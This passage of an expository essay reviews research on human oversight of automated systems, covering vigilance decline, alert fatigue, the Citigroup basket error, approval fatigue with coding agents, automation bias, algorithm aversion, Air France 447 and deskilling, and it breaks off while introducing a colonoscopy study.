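*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts how Norman Mackworth observed radar operators becoming less accurate over long watches during the Second World War. He reproduced the problem in the laboratory with a clock test, in which a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps and the watcher had to report the occasional double step. Detection was clearly worse after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay more attention had no effect.

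A fall in detections can have several causes. In signal detection theory, the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each claim looks and overturns the claims that exceed her threshold. Wrong claims look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

where *h* and *f* are again her catch rate and false-override rate, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose her catch rate drops from 80% to 60% during a shift. Her false overrides give some indication of the reason.

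| | *h* | *f* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Later, if she has raised her threshold | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| Later, if wrong claims stand out less to her | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Later, if she ignores a quarter of the claims | 60% | 7.5% | 1.7 |

In the last row, the reviewer is as perceptive as before whenever she looks, but the figures make her seem both less sensitive and more cautious. Klein and Feltmate raise this problem about the whole literature. Two studies published in 1963 reached different results, one finding a higher threshold and the other lower sensitivity. Some researchers then proposed that thresholds change when events come slowly and that sensitivity falls more when they come fast. More recent work questions the loss of sensitivity, partly because watchers may have stopped looking.

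People also detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The proportion of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%, and both correct detections and false alarms became more common as that proportion rose. If the same holds in the benefits office, better software will lower the reviewer's catch rate. Suppose the software's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and her catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. The share of claims with an uncaught error still drops, from 2% to 0.6%. But for the same amount of work, she now removes 0.4 errors in every 100 claims instead of three.

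The decline in attention is one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but explaining it is still a central problem (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, *Advances in vigilance research*). Underload theories hold that monotony lets the mind wander, while overload theories hold that watching for rare events is hard work and uses up a limited resource. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that early underload theories could not explain why people find these watches tiring and stressful. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a study of electrical brain stimulation, cites evidence for overload from some experiments in which heavier demands made the decline steeper, and evidence for underload from findings that people who reported doing things mindlessly performed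 worse when targets were rare.

Young and Stanton proposed in 2002 that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit an easy task. In their driving simulator, automation controlled the speed, the steering or both while drivers compared rotated shapes as a side task. The more the car did, the fewer shapes drivers judged correctly for each second they spent looking at them. Young and Stanton concluded that the drivers had less attention available, so a driver who suddenly had to take over would start at a disadvantage. A simpler explanation is that drivers with time to spare did the side task more slowly.

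### When warnings lose their force

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to warnings after receiving too many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. Clinicians might be too overloaded to pick out the useful alerts, or they might become desensitised to an alert they see repeatedly. The researchers analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013, which contained about 1.27 million reminders, for instance about vaccines or screening, and 326,000 drug alerts.

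Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. This is a relative fall, so an acceptance rate of 20% would drop to about 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were such repeats.

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although desensitisation would predict a decline. The first result is weaker than it looks, because an annual count of visits is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when a reminder appeared. Clinicians accepted under 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance of those alerts had almost no room to fall further.

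*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence of habit. It studied a new alert at a hospital campus in Singapore that asked physicians whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Over 20 months, 1,152 physicians received the alert 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 72.5% of all the alerts within three seconds. The average time a physician spent on the alert fell from 5.9 seconds the first time to 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

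Wang and colleagues modelled the strength of the habit, *H*, as a running average of past behaviour. After each alert, *H* moves a fraction α of the way towards 1 if the physician dismisses it, and towards 0 if she responds:

*H*(new) = *H* + α(*a* − *H*),

where *a* is 1 for a dismissal and 0 otherwise. If α is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise *H* from 0 to 0.65. Physicians with a stronger habit by this measure were more likely to dismiss the next alert, even when the researchers compared each physician only with herself. But quick dismissals were not always careless. The alert appeared every time a physician opened the patient's record until someone responded to it, and a physician who had seen it sixty times did not need to read it again to know what it asked.

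More recent studies also find that clinicians respond less as alerts multiply, but they give reasons not to count every dismissed alert as a failure. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerting found mainly negative effects, and staff in some hospitals ignored alarms or switched them off. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, each additional alert made an override more likely, but many patients had already taken the drug without trouble, so clinicians may well have been right to override the alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore recommends that hospitals also monitor response times, reasons for overrides and effects on patients.

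### The Citigroup error of May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened next and why the two British regulators fined the firm.

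The trader did check the size of the basket, but a price feed was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed the value as −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected number and continued. Other fields on the screen had the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings in a single list. Only 18 were visible at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. Sixty-five of the warnings concerned hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest soft blocks. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and gave no figure because of the missing price. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling through the list.

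The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders. A second box then showed the total for the remaining basket, about $196 billion, for the trader to confirm, and the trader clicked "OK". Citigroup's trading algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order at 09:10, and the firm lost $48 million.

Neither regulator describes the trader as tired or establishes how often similar pop-ups had appeared before, so the case does not prove alert fatigue. The PRA does note that traders could click through the pop-ups "with ease". The layout of the list cannot be the whole explanation either, because the second box was short and gave a figure thousands of times too large. The earlier check had failed because a wrong number happened to match the expected one. A risk report finally alerted the trader at 09:07. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion in one direction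 but showed $800 million in the other.

Other staff had the chance to notice the order. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. That desk was answering clients' questions about a sudden fall in European share prices, which it did not initially connect with an order from its own firm. A second team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team's email arrived 20 minutes after the cancellation.

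Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped the whole order, whether or not anyone read the warnings.

### People who supervise AI

Coding agents have brought the same problem to software developers. An agent may ask for permission before each command, and users who approve many requests stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. They do reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks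 or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

Anthropic also tested how many dangerous commands people catch. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The catch rate of Turan's simulated reviewer started at 100% and never fell below 20%, so even the testers' early rate was lower than the simulation's minimum.

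Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces most of these approvals, and the testers were not protecting their own code. Part of the decline within sessions may also have arisen because people who got through 50 requests were faster and less careful from the start. Still, the result measures performance, whereas most of the evidence about people who supervise AI is self-reported.

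*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), the best-known survey, covered 1,488 workers in the United States. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry", a kind of mental fatigue (Axios, 2026, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*). Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*). Some said they made more small mistakes, but nobody counted them. The survey can't establish whether supervising AI causes the fatigue, because employers may be more likely to ask people with demanding jobs to do it.

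For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mainly on computers. They coined the word "botsitting" for the work of making AI usable, which respondents estimated took 6.4 hours a week. Respondents spent only 2.2 of those hours supervising outputs. They spent another 2.3 giving the AI background information and 1.7 debugging, which they found the most exhausting part.

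In the same survey, 41% said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain. The survey also found that 69% admit to "botshitting", but this figure is less informative because it includes people who used unapproved tools or blamed AI for their own mistakes. Glean, which published the survey, sells workplace AI that draws on a company's own information, so it has an interest in the finding that workers whose AI has better access to such information are less worn out. Workers who reported the greatest gains from AI spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported the least, so some of this effort is probably worthwhile.

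Conklin and colleagues consider a sailor on a submarine who handles the combat system and also watches a security display for nearly a thousand devices. The display lists signs of an intrusion alongside outdated printer software, and some alerts never clear because they result from how the system was installed. The sailor learns to ignore the display. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it has manoeuvred in the past hour. When the estimate is high, software would hold back low-value alerts, unless open communications made an attack more likely. They have not tested whether these data predict how well people review alerts, and call the idea "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

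### Less work or duller work

The clearest gains come from removing items that never needed a decision. If a pop-up about missing postcodes appears on every claim and nobody acts on it, removing it saves the reviewer time and makes the remaining warnings more informative. Ancker and colleagues suggest starting with repeated alerts for the same patient. A hard block can stop actions that nobody should ever approve, even when the reviewer is exhausted. Citigroup added one with a $4 billion limit for its London basket trades within two weeks of the error.

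Giving routine work to a machine has more mixed effects. According to the CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI Use*, workers in Bedard and colleagues' survey who used AI for repetitive tasks reported less burnout but not less mental fatigue. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* explains that burnout concerns physical and emotional distress, while acute mental fatigue comes from straining attention and working memory beyond their limits.

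The kind of work left to her matters more than the amount. If the software in the benefits office improves until only 3 of its 600 daily claims are wrong, and she must still approve all 600, she has a vigilance task much like Mackworth's. Breaks would help her, but urging her to concentrate probably would not. If instead the software still makes 30 errors a day, and a filter sends her 100 claims containing 20 of them, she has four minutes for each claim and a reason to look closely, because one in five needs correcting. But the other ten errors never reach her. Even if she catches 80% of the errors she sees, she stops only 16 of the 30, so the filter is an improvement only if she would have caught fewer than 16 by glancing at all 600 claims.

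## How reviewers come to accept wrong recommendations

A rested reviewer with the whole file and four minutes to read it can still approve a wrong refusal, because the software's answer is the first thing she sees. For example, a claimant's March payslip might include a one-off payment for unused holiday, which the software has counted as regular pay. The screen shows a proposed refusal and the reason, "income above limit".

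The reviewer now starts from that answer instead of from the payslips. This is anchoring, in which a first figure or judgement pulls later ones towards it. She asks whether the income could be above the limit, opens the March payslip, finds a high figure and stops without comparing it with February's. If she does notice the holiday pay, she may doubt herself before she doubts the software, because it was right about the last fifty claims and may be applying a rule she has forgotten. It is then easiest for her to approve the recommendation.

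### Anchoring and the search for evidence

People can be drawn to the first answer they see, whether or not it comes from a machine. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes a 2021 experiment in which doctors made diagnoses after reading advice. Humans had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. The more expert doctors rated advice lower when it had the AI label, but bad advice made their diagnoses worse under either label. Barot suggests that the advice may have influenced them simply because they had not yet formed their own view.

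A wrong suggestion can also change what evidence a person collects afterwards. For *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute asked 105 physicians whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were meaningless. The physicians saw each result immediately. They treated 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones, then rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 and 51 out of 100. The correct rating was 50 for both. The average physician therefore left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug.

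In a second experiment with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it at 68 for "high" patients and 47 for "low" ones. They had left most of the "low" patients untreated, so a shortage of comparisons can't explain the whole error. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible for someone who knew nothing about an invented disease and probably assumed that the AI had passed its tests. The ratings are harder to justify this way, because the physicians had seen 60 results by then.

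How far people search also depends on how much effort it takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice only when checking took less effort than doing the task from scratch. A link to the payslip line that the software misread would make checking easier, but a note saying "income above limit" would not.

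### Bias, complacency and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two kinds of error it produces. A reviewer makes an omission error when, for example, she misses an overpayment because the software didn't flag it. She makes a commission error when she follows the software's recommendation to refuse an entitled claimant, even though the payslips contradict it.

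Complacency is a failure to monitor closely enough, usually when the machine has been reliable and other work competes for attention. A complacent reviewer answers emails as claims go through, while a reviewer with automation bias may open a claim, read the recommendation carefully and accept it without looking further. Parasuraman and Manzey compared complacency and automation bias in a 2010 review and concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both in experts and novices, and reported that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

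Agreeing with a machine that turns out to be wrong isn't always a sign of either. Suppose that a claim has only two possible outcomes, that the software is right in a share *a* of cases and the reviewer in a share *b*, and that they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the software is right is

*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)].

If the software is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, the software is right in 83% of their disagreements, so a reviewer who knew nothing else would do better to defer. If an update lowers the software's accuracy to 60%, it is right in only 27% of disagreements, and habitually deferring to it does harm. But the reviewer usually does know something else. A payslip that plainly shows holiday pay is better evidence about this claim than anyone's average accuracy, and disregarding it is automation bias even if the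 software has an excellent record.

Expertise offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps overstate the harm from bad advice because they also include the help from good advice, but even the very experienced radiologists made many mistakes by following wrong suggestions.

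### Why rare errors are harder to see

Better software gives reviewers more reason to trust it. It also makes errors rarer and so easier to miss, as in the experiment with rows of discs. Vision researchers call this tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the trials and 30% of those that appeared in 1%. According to the trade news report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers in ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where cancers were common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in airport screeners and drivers, and that most attempts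 to reduce it have had little success.

One explanation is that reviewers sensibly become more reluctant to object when errors become rarer. In the first example of the benefits office, the reviewer corrected 30 errors in 1,000 claims and wrongly changed 19 claims, so 61% of her objections were justified. If the software's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and she works exactly as before, she will correct six errors and wrongly change about 20 claims, so only 23% of her objections will be justified. A reviewer who hears about her mistakes will learn to object less, and will accept more of the remaining errors.

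Another explanation is that her mind wanders and she stops weighing the evidence. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention. The two explanations call for different remedies, since telling the reviewer that she objects too rarely might change her threshold but would not stop her mind from wandering. Either way, she has adapted to a system that is nearly always right, and is poorly prepared if it suddenly gets worse.

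### What happened when a reliable system failed

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated a decline in an AI's accuracy in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants classified each of 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the AI's help. Final-year medical students made up 37.5% of the group, resident physicians 39.6% and more experienced doctors 22.9%. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but secretly set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

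Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Average final accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The second group's first answers, which measured unaided performance, did not get significantly worse. Participants could still hear the difference, but they increasingly gave up correct answers or never reached them.

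In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, so the participants made the results worse by overriding it. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants' 58% accuracy means they caught 58% of the errors and accepted 42%.

Few participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned a decline without being asked, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Many had therefore repeatedly rejected the system's recommendations without concluding that it had broken down. A hospital that relied on them to report the fault might not have learned of it for a long time.

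Self-doubt may have contributed. In the decide-first group, participants' confidence in their first answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI didn't drop until the fourth block. By the formula above, someone who believed the AI's advertised 96% accuracy and thought she was right three times in four would expect the AI to be right in eight of nine disagreements. Schlicker and colleagues treat the self-doubt explanation as tentative because the analysis was exploratory.

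The paper lists several other limits. The study took place in a laboratory and covered one small part of a diagnosis, with no patient to examine and no other test results. Reliability only fell, and did so quickly, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. All participants went through the blocks in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results. The study also can't separate the effects of the mismatched pictures and the wrong recommendations, though the decide-first group had the same mismatched pictures when giving their first answers, which were largely unchanged. Only 24 people provided the unaided baseline.

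### Judging before seeing the answer

The decide-first procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people before they quickly accept an answer and makes them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. If reviewers accept wrong recommendations because they anchor on them, forming a view before seeing the recommendation should help.

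The best-known evidence for this comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the most carbohydrate-rich ingredient. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table gives the averages for choosing which ingredient to remove.

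| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but on the meals where the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from roughly 72% to 67%, because participants had become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. The three forms of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't favour deciding first over the other two.

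The heart-sound study was worse for the idea. In the last block, the decide-first group scored 52% and the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Individual scores varied so widely that this 13-point gap has a standard error of about seven points, so by itself it could be chance. The two groups did differ significantly in how their performance changed across the four blocks, but the result is better evidence that forcing people to decide first failed to help than that it does harm.

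Another possible reason for the gap applies only to a system that is always wrong. When there are only two answers, such a system contradicts every correct first answer and agrees with every mistaken one. The decide-first participants therefore received ten misleading verdicts on judgements they had just made. If they came to doubt their own hearing, having to answer first would have given them more occasions to do so.

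A larger trial with a mostly accurate AI found that the order made little difference. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with theirs. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not significantly different. But the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine percentage points. The trial mainly tested whether people benefit from good advice, so it can't show which order is safer when the advice is bad.

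The study did find a problem with deciding before seeing the AI's answer. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer but, judging by the transcripts, its analysis seemed to lean towards that answer anyway. A benefits reviewer who types her view into the same chat as the claim may get her own opinion back and mistake it for confirmation. She would do better to record her view somewhere the software can't read.

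According to *AI Watchdog*, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly with participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Together, these trials give an organisation little reason to expect that asking reviewers for a first answer will by itself make them catch more errors. It does record what they would have decided unaided, and it may help them keep their skills.

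### Ignoring most advice and still absorbing its bias

Reviewers can also resist a machine's advice without correcting it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. Its 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

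A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals chose the AI's preferred applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the difference in grades was large, and they followed the fair and the generic AI equally often. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

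The discriminatory AI nevertheless changed whom they chose. Professionals without an AI slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared among those with the fair AI, and those with the generic AI favoured men. A weak influence can have this effect if it is always in the same direction. If people would otherwise choose the woman 52% of the time, an AI that switches one in twenty of all choices from the woman to the man lowers her share to 47%.

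The Commission's two summaries of the experiment are both true, though they seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) warned that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. The overseers mostly followed their own preferences and adopted some of the AI's, but an organisation that saw its staff overrule the AI in nearly half of cases might conclude that they were protecting applicants.

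The experiment also shows why people may disagree about which recommendations are wrong. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85% for hiring), so its advice was profitable as well as discriminatory. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to prove a machine has unduly influenced an overseer if people dispute what the fair outcome would have been. In follow-up interviews, the experiment's participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

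### When people resist wrong advice

Barot describes a 2015 study of algorithm aversion in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, even though the human error rate was up to twice as high. People forgave human mistakes more easily. In the benefits office, a reviewer who remembers one absurd refusal might overturn good recommendations for months, which would raise her false-override rate without necessarily raising her catch rate.

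The strongest evidence that people can selectively resist software's recommendations comes from a child welfare hotline. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 and labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory to investigate. A worker needed a supervisor's approval to close such a case. A technical fault turned some of the model's inputs into zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the recalculated scores.

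Workers investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underrated cases and in 15% of the rest, which suggests that the call workers had noticed real problems.

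This resistance was only partial, since the workers still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases, compared with about 45% of cases overall. Many of the errors were small, so some of those families may have been at fairly high risk anyway. Errors were also defined by comparison with the model's own repaired score, and the faulty scores were not assigned at random. But the workers were trained staff handling real reports of abuse, conditions that no laboratory study can reproduce.

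A recent trial in ordinary clinics also found less copying than the laboratory results might suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assistance with those of physicians who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The physicians evidently didn't copy the chatbot's text wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

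De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where someone could already know the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. The heart-sound, hiring and hotline cases fit this pattern reasonably well. The physicians who tested the invented drug are an exception, because they were predicting how patients would respond and still trusted the labels.

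A better explanation is what other information each person had. The call workers had heard the caller, and they had time to open the family's records, which still contained the correct information when the score was wrong. The physicians in the heart-sound study had one ambiguous recording and a machine with an impressive reputation. The hiring professionals had strong preferences, which led them to override the AI but gave them no way to tell when it was wrong. The benefits reviewer is in the call workers' position if she can open the payslips and has time to read them, but closer to the physicians' if she sees only the software's summary.

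The hotline staff had also all learned to screen calls before the score existed, so they knew how to read the raw records and what a worrying case looked like. That advantage may not last, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not say whether people hired after the software arrived would resist its mistakes as well.

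## Loss of understanding and skill

People who supervise machines may lack the knowledge that helped the hotline workers resist wrong scores. They may lose track of the current case within minutes, or lose a skill over months without practice. Others never learned the skill because software was already doing the work when they started their careers.

When its software breaks down, a benefits office might find that one reviewer doesn't know which letters the software has already sent, another can't remember how to average irregular earnings, and a trainee has never calculated an award by hand. A good handover note would solve the first problem, and a week's practice might solve the second, but neither would give the trainee the skills of a caseworker.

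### Losing track of the situation

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels, each dependent on the one below. Suppose a reviewer takes over a half-finished claim.

- Level 1 is perception. She sees that the software has written to the claimant's employer twice.
- Level 2 is comprehension. She understands that the employer disputes the dates, so the earnings figure is provisional.
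- Level 3 is projection. She expects the figure to change next week and holds back the decision letter.

People who must take over from a machine they have been watching often do worse than people who were doing the work all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris tested it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants chose routes in a simulated driving task, with an expert system whose role ranged from none to full control. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

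Participants who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure than those who had worked manually. They had noticed as much of the basic information as the others but understood less of what it meant, so their loss was at level 2. People lost less understanding when the software left more of the decision to them. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving an answer. The task was too short for fading skill to explain the delay. A reviewer could therefore watch her screen closely all afternoon and still be slow to take over.

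### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report* (2012). The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

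The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he didn't identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

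In Endsley's terms, the pilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings, but they never understood that the aircraft was stalling and didn't foresee what the climb would do. The automation contributed by handing them the problem without clearly displaying that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent.

The BEA also identified causes that had little to do with years of watching an autopilot. The airline had begun replacing the type of probe that iced up, but not yet on this aircraft. The captain had left the cockpit without clearly dividing the work between the co-pilots, and surprise soon disrupted their cooperation. The stall warning also misled them because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data. It could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to trigger it.

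The accident is weak evidence that the pilots had lost a skill they once had, because the BEA found that they had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. The failure was survivable, since crews in earlier incidents had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control, but it left very little time to work out from scratch what the aircraft was doing.

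### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested more directly whether automation weakens pilots' skills. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised.

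The pilots had more trouble with the reasoning that manual flight requires. Without the map display, some lost track of the aircraft's position or were unsure which navigational step came next, and some didn't recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. This could be because pilots who understood less found it harder to stay interested, rather than because wandering thoughts weakened their skills. The study had only 16 participants and no measurements from before they flew automated aircraft, so it can't establish how much skill anyone had lost.

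The evidence on hand-flying is mixed, since other aviation research has linked heavy automation to weaker manual control. But a claims reviewer's work is more like the navigation tasks than like holding an aircraft level. If Casner and colleagues are right, she may still move through the screens fluently after she can no longer work out what a claim should be worth.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

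Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, is a common measure of their performance. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how this rate changed after four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

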